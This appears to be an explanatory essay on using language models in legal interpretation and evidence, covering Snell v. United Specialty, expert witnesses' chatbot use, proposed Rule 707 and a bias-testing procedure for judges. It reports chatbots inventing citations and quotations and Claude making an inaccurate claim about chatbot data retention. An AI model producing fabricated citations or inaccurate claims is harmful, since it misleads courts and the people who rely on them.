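James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden. Someone was hurt on it, the client's family sued, and Snell's insurer refused to defend him. *Using ChatGPT to Interpret Insurance Policies*, by the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, explains that his policy generally covered claims arising from "landscaping". The parties therefore argued about whether installing the trampoline counted as landscaping.

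In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means. Snell had said in his application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application was part of the policy.

Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion about the word. Dictionaries had not given him a satisfying answer, so he had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which replied that installing an in-ground trampoline could be landscaping. Google's chatbot agreed. His case for taking such answers seriously runs roughly as follows:

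1. Courts usually read an undefined word in a contract or statute as ordinary people would understand it.
2. Language models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, from Hemingway novels and doctoral dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads.
3. Models take account of context, so they can distinguish the bat in a cave from the bat in a baseball game.
4. Their answers are therefore evidence of how ordinary people use words.
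5. This evidence is cheap and anyone can obtain it, whereas surveys are expensive and judges can choose among dictionaries.

Newsom proposed only that courts consider using models alongside dictionaries and other aids. He raised several objections himself, including that models can invent answers and that litigants or developers might manipulate them.

Newsom returned to the idea a few months later in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. Dictionaries define "physically" and "restrained" but not the phrase. Newsom put the question to three chatbots ten times each. The 30 answers differed in wording and length but shared the core meaning of limiting someone's movement by bodily force or a device. The variation bothered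 him at first, but he decided that 30 people would also have given slightly different answers.

The court upheld the longer sentence because its earlier decisions required it, so the chatbots did not determine the outcome of either case. Newsom still favours using them. Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* quotes him as writing that models are not perfect, but "it would be myopic to ignore them".

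### Do models learn from ordinary people?

The second premise is loosely true. Web corpora contain the writing of millions of people who are not lawyers or lexicographers, a much wider group than the contributors to any dictionary. But "ordinary people" in the legal rule means something like the general public, or the people who buy this kind of policy, and training corpora are not a representative sample of either.

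Developers' filters widen the difference. Dolma 3's filtering, for example, favors pages that resemble helpful answers. The training data may also tilt toward commercial uses of a word like "landscaping", because many of the pages that use it presumably advertise landscaping firms, which have a reason to describe their services broadly. The data include nothing from an Alabama homeowner who has only used the word in conversation.

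Newsom acknowledged that models miss speech that never goes online and so may undercount people with poor internet access. He thought this was a real problem but not a reason to reject models, partly because older tools have it too. His view is fair for the many words that nearly all English speakers use the same way, since the choice of training text hardly matters for those. But such words seldom reach an appeals court. The disputes there are mostly about words whose usage varies, and the choice of text could decide which usage the model treats as normal.

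The move from the second premise to the fourth has a bigger gap. Even if a corpus recorded ordinary usage perfectly, a chatbot doesn't report what is in it. Post-training changes which answers the model gives and how confidently it phrases them. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) base much of their argument on this in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It*. A chatbot is a commercial product, and its developer's design choices affect the answers a judge gets about a word.

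Repeating the question, as Newsom did in *Deleon*, measures how much the model's answers vary, not how much people disagree. Suppose people divide 80 to 20 over whether a phrase covers some act, and post-training has moved the model's answers to 94 to 6, as in the eviction example. The chance that ten people picked at random all give the majority answer is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰), but for ten runs of the model it is about 54 per cent (0.94¹⁰). A judge who saw ten matching answers could easily conclude that the public was united when a fifth of it disagreed. Asking two more chatbots helps less than it seems, because companies train their models on much of the same web text.

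The age of the text matters too, though less for a recent insurance policy than for a statute from 1950.

### What happened when researchers tested the idea

In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues asked models whether insurance policies covered various events, then compared the answers with existing human judgments of the same scenarios. Some models reached very different conclusions when the researchers changed the format of a question but not the situation it described. The models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with the human judgments, and the correlation varied a good deal between models and formats.

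The instability is a bigger problem for Newsom's proposal than the modest correlation. A judge uses one or two wordings and can't know whether a third would have reversed the answer. In a contested case, each side could also try fifty wordings and show the court the one that suits it best.

Choi (2025) reached a similar result by different methods in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, combining large-scale tests of models with a new survey of people. The models' judgments depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, and the way Choi converted the output into an answer. (Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly can give a different answer from letting the model write a reply.) Leading models did not assess ordinary meaning accurately, and Choi found evidence that post-training, a step Newsom's argument leaves out, was part of the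 reason. If so, more or better pretraining text would not necessarily fix the problem.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2025) separate two questions in *Generative Misinterpretation*: whether a method gives consistent results, and whether those results measure what they are supposed to. They argue that asking chatbots meets neither standard. The distinction is useful because more consistent results can be mistaken for evidence that they measure the right thing. A developer could make a model give the same answer to every rewording of the trampoline question, and that answer could still differ from what most Alabamians would say.

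*Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (Engel and McAdams, 2024) provides the best experimental support for Newsom. It uses the classic puzzle of whether a rule banning "vehicles" from a park covers things such as a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard. More than 2,800 English speakers had answered the same questions in an earlier survey. Engel and McAdams ran each prompt 100 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo to get a distribution of answers they could compare with the human one. Several prompts failed. The one that worked best asked about beliefs and had the model answer on a graded scale.

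This shows that a model can sometimes approximate a survey, which is more than the critics' results alone would suggest. But Engel and McAdams could tell which prompt worked because they already had the survey. A court deciding what "landscaping" means has no such survey, and if it had one, it wouldn't need the model. Researchers could test whether a prompt that worked for "vehicle" also works for many unrelated words. If it does, the method would be valuable.

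Defenders also reply that the critics tested particular models, some of which are now old, and that newer ones may be steadier. That is possible, but a better model is not automatically a better guide to ordinary usage, since post-training aims at helpful and correct answers rather than typical ones. Their stronger reply is that judges already rely on their own intuition and on whichever dictionary appeals to them, so a flawed new source might still improve their decisions. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman 2024) makes a version of this argument for contracts, presenting models as a cheap and accessible way to estimate what the parties meant. The argument supports using a chatbot to find readings the judge has missed, but not giving weight to the chatbot's conclusion, because an unreliable source can make a judge more confident without making the decision more accurate.

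### How corpus linguistics differs

Some American judges already use corpus linguistics, which looks for patterns in a documented collection of real texts. To study "landscaping", a researcher would search for the word, read a sample of the sentences that contain it, and record what work each one describes. The opposing party in a case can run the same search, read the same sentences, and dispute how the researcher classified them.

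In *Artificial Meaning?*, Lee and Egbert (2024) defend this method against the *Snell* proposal. They argue that a chatbot gives a court a conclusion instead of data. A judge can read ChatGPT's statement that a trampoline may be landscaping, but cannot see any sentence in which someone used "landscaping" that way.

Corpus linguistics has trouble with rare cases. Few texts discuss in-ground trampolines, so a search might return no example of a landscaper installing one. People might still call that job landscaping, since the lack of examples would show only that they seldom write about it. Newsom also objected that someone has to choose the corpus and classify the results. Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), whose survey Engel and McAdams used as their benchmark, found that dictionaries and corpus searches can both lead to answers that ordinary people reject.

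The corpus method is easier to check than a model's answer, but it is not clearly more accurate. The two could be combined. A model could sort thousands of sentences by meaning while a person checked a sample, and the underlying text would still be available to inspect. If the model was trained on a fully published corpus like Dolma 3, a court could also look at how the training data used the word.

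### Experts who used chatbots

Ordinary meaning is a question of law, and judges have long consulted books about it on their own initiative. But evidence about facts comes from the parties, who can challenge it. Two American cases show how such a challenge works when an expert has used a chatbot.

The first case arose from a 2020 explosion at a Houston factory. Survivors sued 3M, which maintained the factory's gas detectors, and 3M paid an engineer $90,000 for an independent report. When the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned the engineer before trial, one noticed a document that seemed machine-written. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), the session stopped for three hours while the engineer gathered 350 pages of his ChatGPT logs.

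The engineer's ChatGPT logs were worse for 3M than his report. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, quotes a prompt asking for an "exceptional expert witness report" that would clear the company entirely. In another exchange, the engineer uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, the plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 per cent of the report and that the engineer had designed the report to favour 3M. 3M tried to have its own expert disqualified, and the plaintiffs called him to the stand themselves.

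In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30 per cent responsible for the explosion and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026). The jurors did not have to decide whether ChatGPT is biased, and nobody can tell how much the logs influenced them. *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reports that in May another jury had blamed the explosion solely on the factory's owner. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

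The bias that the plaintiffs exposed came from the prompt. A model trained on balanced text might have written much the same report if told what to conclude. The plaintiffs could prove the slant because the engineer's instructions still existed and he had to hand them over. If he had asked a neutral question and received a slanted answer, his logged prompts would not have revealed the bias.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court that handles wills and trusts addressed reliability directly. A beneficiary accused a trustee of keeping a holiday property in the Bahamas for too long, and the beneficiary's expert calculated what the trust would have earned by investing the money instead. The expert had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, but at the hearing he could not remember what he had asked it, say which sources it used, or explain how it worked.

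Judge Jonathan Schopf then tried Copilot himself, asking it on three court computers what $250,000 in a particular investment fund would have grown to between 2004 and 2021. It answered $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers differ by only about 0.3 per cent, but the question has one correct answer, which a calculator would have given every time.

Schopf rejected the expert's damages figure, which had other faults too, and noted that nobody had offered any evidence that Copilot was reliable. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that such evidence should face a *Frye* hearing, where a New York court asks whether the relevant experts generally accept a method. His test with three computers was a good way to expose inconsistency, but it could not have exposed a consistent error, because all three could give the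 same wrong answer. Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and quoted its cautious reply. That reply is weak evidence for the same reason that ChatGPT's statements about itself were in the Colombian case.

Invented references are easier to catch than either problem. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* describes how a federal judge in Washington ended a lawsuit after finding false, bot-generated citations in a key expert's report.

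### Proposed Rule 707

In federal courts, Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on AI. The party offering the testimony must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions, which concern its usefulness, its factual basis, the expert's method and how the expert applied that method. The rule leaves a gap when a party offers a program's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

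The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, published a first draft of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The draft applied Rule 702's conditions to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. In May 2026 the committee preferred a new version, which covers products of "artificial intelligence" and requires the party to notify its opponent in advance. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, and other proof could be enough only "in exceptional circumstances".

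To see how the conditions would work, suppose a landlord offers as evidence a program's conclusion that a tenant's messages show she never intended to pay, and an office assistant who ran the program presents it.

| The evidence must | What the landlord would have to show |
|---|---|
| Help the judge or jury | The program adds something to simply reading the messages |
| Rest on sufficient facts or data | It received all the relevant messages, and its training data suits people like this tenant |
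| Come from reliable principles and methods | Tests show that it can infer intentions from messages |
| Reflect a reliable application to the case | The assistant used it as in those tests, without a leading prompt |

The note attached to the draft, which guides judges in applying it, suggests that a court consider whether the training data is "sufficiently representative to render an accurate output for the population involved". The court might also ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the opponent has had enough information about how it works.

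This is a demanding standard for the landlord's program. If the tenant writes in African American English, for instance, a court would want to see the program tested on messages from tenants who write the same way, because models are biased against that dialect.

According to the note, a court should usually exclude a system's output if nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, but an expert can overcome this by showing how the system was trained and that its error rate is low. Output from a closed commercial model might therefore be admissible even if nobody reveals the model's corpus in detail.

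### Objections to the rule

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some critics thought a rule was premature because courts had seen few problems. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Their reply deserves weight because cases in which the defendant cannot afford an expert are unlikely to lead to reported decisions that show the problem.

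Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that it literally covers a computer printout. Changing the term to "artificial intelligence" helps, but the draft's definition, taken from a 2020 statute, includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for human-defined objectives, which seems to cover much ordinary forecasting software.

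The foundation also argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, presumably by giving parties a recognised way to introduce it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems right about the status quo, and the new version's preference for an expert weakens the objection further. A witness at the January hearing objected that Rule 702 was written for human experts, so each judge would have to translate its vocabulary into that of models and algorithms.

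Rule 707 is still a draft and is not binding. In May the committee decided not to seek comments on the new version yet. It wanted technical experts to examine it first, and scheduled a conference with them for its meeting on 15 October 2026, according to Lexvisio (2026). Before that meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date any version could take effect at more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid disputes over its burdens and how to define AI.

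Other courts may have rules or guidance sooner. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence, and the text is expected in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence* page offers question lists that American state judges can use and suggests appointing a neutral expert for technically complex cases.

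### What should a party have to show about the data?

On the stricter view, a party that wants to rely on a model's output should disclose enough about the training data for the other side to challenge it, and give the other side's expert access to the system. If the developer refuses, the court should exclude the output. The main argument is that nobody can cross-examine a program. An opponent who suspects that a human valuer knows only expensive neighbourhoods can question the valuer about it, but can find out what a model learned from only by examining the data or testing the system.

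On the looser view, good test results are enough for a court to rely on a model. Courts do not make a valuer list every book she has read, and a program that has proved accurate on a thousand similar disputes deserves some trust, whatever data it was trained on.

A model's performance matters more than an inventory of its training data, but a court cannot judge test results without knowing something about that data. Suppose a developer tests its model on 100 published cases and reports 90 correct predictions. If 60 of those cases were in the training data and the model answered them correctly from memory, it got 30 of the other 40 right, so its accuracy on new cases, the only kind a court will give it, is 75 per cent.

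A party should therefore have to show at least that the test cases were not in the training data, that they resemble the present case, and that the error rate holds for people like those involved. A developer can usually provide this evidence without publishing its corpus, if necessary under a confidentiality order. In a criminal trial, where the output may help convict someone, the stricter view that access to the system is also necessary seems justified.

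Rule 707 would not apply to a judge who privately asks a chatbot what "landscaping" means, because no party is offering evidence. The judge should at least tell the parties before deciding, and give them the exact prompt, the model version and every answer it produced. A dictionary doesn't need the same disclosure because it is a fixed text that both sides can consult, and its definition does not change with the wording of the question. This difference answers an objection that a defender of *Snell* could raise, that nobody asks for a dictionary's sources. Until someone shows that a method of questioning chatbots agrees with surveys across many words, a judge should give a chatbot's answer about as much weight as a lawyer's suggestion, which the judge may find persuasive but has to support with something else.

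## How can a judge or other user carry out an assessment?

A judge or other user can assess an AI tool by finding out what it was trained on, trying it on made-up cases, and checking its statements against the original sources. Reading the output carefully is a poor defence against a slant on its own. In experiments, people have often moved towards a slanted tool's position while believing its suggestions were balanced.

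### Why careful reading is not enough

An early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them saw suggestions from a model prompted to favour one side. People who saw suggestions favouring social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue in its favour. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of unassisted writers. Only 10 per cent of participants noticed the imbalance when the suggestions matched their own view, and 30 per cent when they did not.

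Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on that study, and his colleagues published two more experiments in March 2026, with over 2,500 participants in total. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw slanted suggestions, including people who accepted none of them, moved almost half a point towards the model's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of assisted writers called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The team tried warning people before and after the task, but "nothing helped", Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

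*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how a text can influence even people who reject what they disagree with. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. A judge reading a summary has the same problem. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, distinguishes errors present in a text, such as an invented case, from omissions. Nothing in the text points to a missing fact, so finding it requires redoing the work.

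The researchers in the experiments above made the models take sides, but ordinary models can also change a text in ways that their users leave uncorrected. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 per cent of the versions and preferred the AI's version to their own 63 per cent of the time. Readers who did not know about the AI thought its versions came from people with more extreme and more confident views.

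Most of the writers had said that they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. But in a follow-up, warning people that it tends to do this did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the effect either, so a judge should not assume that adding "be neutral" to a prompt will fix a summary.

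Warning people about bias in an AI sometimes makes it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) used ChatGPT to argue with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example about rent control. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party made it 23 per cent less persuasive, and a stronger version made it 28 per cent less persuasive. Both warnings had more effect than a general message about bias. But ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' view, so the warnings also made people more resistant to information that was probably correct.

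Noticing a bias may not protect a user from it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans discussed political topics and a city budget with GPT-3.5, which had secret instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points. People who recognised the bias were influenced no less, while those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. The last two findings are correlations, and all these studies tested members of the public on political questions. The effect on judges could be smaller, because a judge can compare the summary with the case file and lawyers may object to mistakes.

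### Do judges and lawyers rely on AI too much?

The evidence on judges is more reassuring, but most of it concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, rather than text-generating AI. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews the research on these scores. In the first randomised trial in a working court, judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but the scores made no significant difference to the rates of wrong decisions. Other studies found that judges often overrode the scores, and one found that the scores' influence declined over time. Nearly all this research comes from the United States. A judge given a risk score still has the rest of the evidence, whereas an AI-generated summary can determine which evidence the judge reads.

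*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial of a chatbot for judges. The trial randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive JudgeGPT with training on how to use it, JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law, or only the general course. JudgeGPT combines an OpenAI model with a search of Pakistani statutes and judgments. About a fifth of the judges' prompts asked it to do substantive work, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing the reasoning. The prompts do not show whether the judges accepted the answers.

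The targeted training moved judges towards summarising and improving text and away from open legal questions, where answers are harder to check. The researchers found no clear change in how judges wrote about women or religion in their opinions. This is good news, but a language model did the scoring, and the researchers note that the test cannot rule out every form of bias in decisions.

A well-designed tool can also make reviewers more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. For half of the decisions, the students had an assistant that linked each recommendation to quotations or tables in the file. Those decisions were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time per legal requirement. Human review without the tool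 was far from perfect. Of 100 such cases that a California court had already decided, 37 contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The study lasted four hours, so it could not test whether people stop checking the assistant's recommendations after months of use.

Some judges have checked too little. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and other errors, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. Experience may teach people to look for such mistakes. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, law students who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, so this does not prove that experience changed their habits. Slant in a summary is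 rarely exposed in such an embarrassing way, so readers have less chance to learn from it.

### An example: a custody dispute

The following procedure is a practical proposal based on this evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. State the task and what an error would cost.
2. Decide which data matters for the task.
3. Read what the developer and vendor have disclosed.
4. Ask the vendor about the gaps.
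5. Test the tool on hypothetical cases.
6. Check its real output against primary sources.
7. Record what you did and found.
8. Decline to use the tool for the task if a necessary question remains unanswered.

In an invented case, two separated parents each want their eight-year-old daughter to live with them. The girl spent two years with her mother's sister, while her mother visited every month and paid the school fees. The father says the mother gave the child up. The mother, who grew up in Ghana, says that relatives in her family often raise a child for a few years while the parents stay involved. The judge has never come across this custom and wants a summary of the law and of the 400-page file. Last year, the legislature required courts to also consider a child's ties to other relatives.

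"Summarise the case" is too broad to assess, so the judge should first divide it into parts:

| Part of the task | What an error could do | Data that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| List the legal factors | Leave out the new factor | The current statute and decisions since the change |
| List the dates and events | Make the stay look longer or the visits rarer | The file |
| Explain the custom | Present ordinary care by relatives as neglect | Evidence from people who know the custom |
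| Explain why the girl lived with her aunt | Adopt one parent's account | Both parents' statements, and the model's assumptions about families |

The last two parts need much stronger evidence than the second, because a summary that treats the two years as abandonment could affect where a child grows up, while a wrong date is easy to correct if someone notices it.

Existing guidance helps with the division. eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* summarises advice by four American judges and a law professor. They consider AI promising for summarising briefs, transcripts and exhibits, but high-risk or inappropriate for weighing evidence and researching facts outside the record. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) is stricter about cases like this one. It says AI should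 not make decisions about family relations, even if a human is involved, or write first drafts that could improperly influence the decision, even subconsciously.

The judge can therefore rule out the third part immediately. The parties should prove, as facts, whether the custom exists and what parents in the mother's family are expected to do. A chatbot's explanation would bring in evidence that neither parent had a chance to challenge.

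### What to ask the vendor

For the other parts, the judge or court authority should read the public summary of the training data and the tool's own documentation. The useful details here are the countries and dates covered, the general model underneath, and any tests of summarising. If the documents mention only "legal resources", the missing details become questions for the vendor:

| Question | Why it matters in this case | Is an answer necessary? |
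|---|---|---|
| Which version of the custody statute does the tool search? | One factor is only a year old | Yes, for the law |
| Which family judgments does it search, and how does it rank them? | Few may involve care by relatives | Yes, for the law |
| Does every statement about the facts link to a page in the file? | The judge needs to check it | Yes, for the facts |
| Have you tested summaries for omissions and for differences between cultural groups? | A high score on legal questions does not measure either | Yes, for the disputed facts, unless the court runs its own test |
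| Which model does the tool use, and will you tell us before you change it? | Test results may not apply to a new version | Yes |
| Who wrote or rated the example answers used to adapt it? | They may share assumptions about what a family is | Helpful |
| Do you keep uploaded files or train on them? | The file contains confidential information about a child | Yes |

Before contacting the vendor, the judge should decide which answers are necessary. Otherwise, the judge may be tempted to treat a question as unimportant once the vendor has refused to answer it.

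### Why not ask the model?

Asking the tool what it learned from is quicker, but its answer is weak evidence, like ChatGPT's statements about its own limits in the Colombian case. Training adjusts a model's numerical settings but does not leave it with a list of the documents used, and an ordinary chatbot cannot search its training data. Its answer is a prediction that may draw on articles about earlier models, examples from post-training, or the developer's system prompt. Any of these could be correct, but the user cannot tell which the model is using. If the tool searches the web and links to the developer's documentation, the user can treat that documentation, rather than the tool's answer, as the evidence.

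A barristers' blog shows how an assessment can go wrong. In December 2025, UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) summarised the guidance for judges in England and Wales, including its warning that public chatbots remember every question and can use it to answer other people. An AI expert then sent the blog a reply generated by Claude, which stated that the warning was inaccurate and that the major chatbots do not, by default, keep conversations to train on. According to the blog, the only way to check this claim was to ask another chatbot, which might be no more reliable.

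Reading each company's terms was a better method. OpenAI's terms for personal accounts allowed it to train on conversations unless the user opted out, so Claude was wrong about ChatGPT on that point. Claude may still have been right that the guidance exaggerated how directly one user's words reach another. A company's terms can also be incomplete or out of date, but they have a date and an author, and the company can be held to them.

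### Testing with paired prompts

A court can test for one kind of bias by giving the tool pairs of files that are identical except for the parties' culture. The facts should be hypothetical, because an edited real case could still expose the family, and because the tester needs to know exactly what each file contains.

For the custody dispute, the tester could write 20 short files, each about a different mother whose child stayed with relatives. Each file has two copies, one in which the mother's family comes from Ghana and one in which it comes from Denmark. The files leave out names, because these could also suggest the family's origin. The tester runs each copy in a new conversation, using the same prompt and settings as for real work. A colleague then hides the countries in the summaries and shuffles each pair, and a reader marks which summary is less favourable to the mother. The reader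 needs criteria fixed in advance, such as whether the summary mentions her visits and how early it gives her reasons.

Two summaries of the same file can differ by chance, so a single striking pair proves little. If the mother's origin made no difference, each pair that differed would be like a coin toss. Suppose that all 20 pairs differ and the Ghanaian mother gets the worse summary in 15. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

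2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04,

where C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 pairs from 20. This calculation is called a two-sided sign test. Researchers commonly treat a result below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Pairs with no difference do not count:

| Pairs that differ | Pairs in the more common direction | Probability if origin made no difference |
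|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.04 |

Five pairs are therefore too few, even if they all point the same way. Even 20 pairs can miss a serious problem. If the tool treated the Ghanaian mother worse in 70 per cent of pairs, a test with 20 pairs would find 15 or more such pairs only about 42 per cent of the time. A result of 13 or 14 is a reason to test more files, not proof that the tool is fair.

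The bigger weakness is that the test only finds differences between the two versions. If the tool describes both mothers as having "left" their children, it passes, even though it presents care by relatives as abandonment. The tester can check for this using a list of the important facts in each file, such as the visits, the school fees and the father's agreement to the stay. The list also reveals omissions, because the tester wrote the file and knows what belongs in the summary.

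A difference between the outputs does not necessarily show prejudice. A model may explain the custom at greater length for a Danish family because it is less common in Denmark. The test also leaves out other clues to culture, including names, addresses and dialect. Worledge and colleagues ran a larger test of their debt assistant by swapping names in 155 real cases, using eight kinds of name that suggested different races and genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. But their assistant answered factual questions, such as whether a creditor had proved the date of the last payment. A summary of why a mother sent her child to relatives leaves much more room for bias.

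### Checking the real summary

Before opening the tool's summary, the judge should read both parents' statements, because they are too important to read first in summarized form, and note the points in dispute. The judge does not have to read all 400 pages first. Starting with the statements makes it easier to spot an omission in the summary, and is similar to Naaman's habit of writing down his thoughts before asking AI for help.

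To check the law, the judge should compare the tool's list of factors with the official statute, which would show whether the new factor is missing. Each cited decision has to exist, still be good law and support the statement it is cited for. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) questions whether AI tools that don't check for that support are an adequate safeguard, although they can still save time by separating easy citations from difficult ones.

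AI checkers also raise many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors that the researchers had put into excerpts from legal briefs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was 55 per cent, which implies that only about two in five of its warnings were correct. A checker like this is useful for deciding what to read first, but a result with no warnings does not replace reading the decisions.

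The record can be short, but it should include the tool and its version, the date, the prompts and outputs, the vendor's answers, any test results, and what the judge checked and corrected. If a party later objects to the summary, the judge can show what the tool contributed. Without a record, a second judge would have to repeat the whole assessment.

Suppose the vendor confirms that the tool searches the current statute and links every fact to a page, but will not say whether anyone has tested its summaries for cultural differences. The court has not tested them either. If the other necessary answers are satisfactory, the judge could use the tool to list the legal factors and the dates, and check both. The judge should not use it to explain why the girl lived with her aunt. For that, the judge should work from the parents' statements and the evidence about the custom.

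### Clinicians and journalists

A clinician could follow the same steps before using a tool to summarise a patient's notes. Serious errors might be a missing allergy or an understated symptom, and the data that matters most comes from patients similar to this one. The clinician could test the tool on pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's ethnicity or first language. Unlike in the custody test, some differences between the summaries might be medically justified, so clinicians should decide in advance which ones would be. The primary sources are the full notes, the test results and the patient.

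A clinician should also be careful after they stop using the tool, because people who have worked with a biased system can go on to make the same errors without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports this effect in a simulated diagnosis task.

For a journalist, the main danger may be a one-sided account that looks like common knowledge. A reporter using a tool for background on a foreign conflict should find out which languages and news sources it searches, and remember that copies of government scripts can appear on ordinary websites. The reporter could also use paired prompts that describe an invented incident with the two countries swapped. The reporter should then trace every important claim to a document or a person, because ten websites repeating one press release are still one source. The reporter should keep confidential sources' names and documents out of the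 test, and out of any tool the newsroom has not approved for them.

### Which steps belong to institutions?

One judge cannot reasonably write 20 files, read 40 summaries and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. Williams found that New York's rules and guidelines often leave such testing to individuals. The rules and guidelines ask lawyers and judges to understand a tool's limits, but reliable error rates for legal tasks do not exist. At least one judge has improvised experiments while deciding a case. Guidance tells legal aid programmes to track their own error rates.

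Court authorities, hospitals and news organisations should ask vendors the questions, write the answers into contracts, run the tests and repeat them after updates. They are also better placed to train people for particular tasks, as the Pakistani judicial academy did. Several courts could share a set of hypothetical files, as long as they keep some private so vendors cannot adapt their tools to the test.

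The individual still has to define the task, read the essential documents, check the sources and decide whether to rely on the result. An official list of approved tools does not settle that decision. In New York's courts, approval by the technology division means that a product is technically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. A judge in the custody case should therefore ask whether the court has tested the tool on family files, and what the tests showed.
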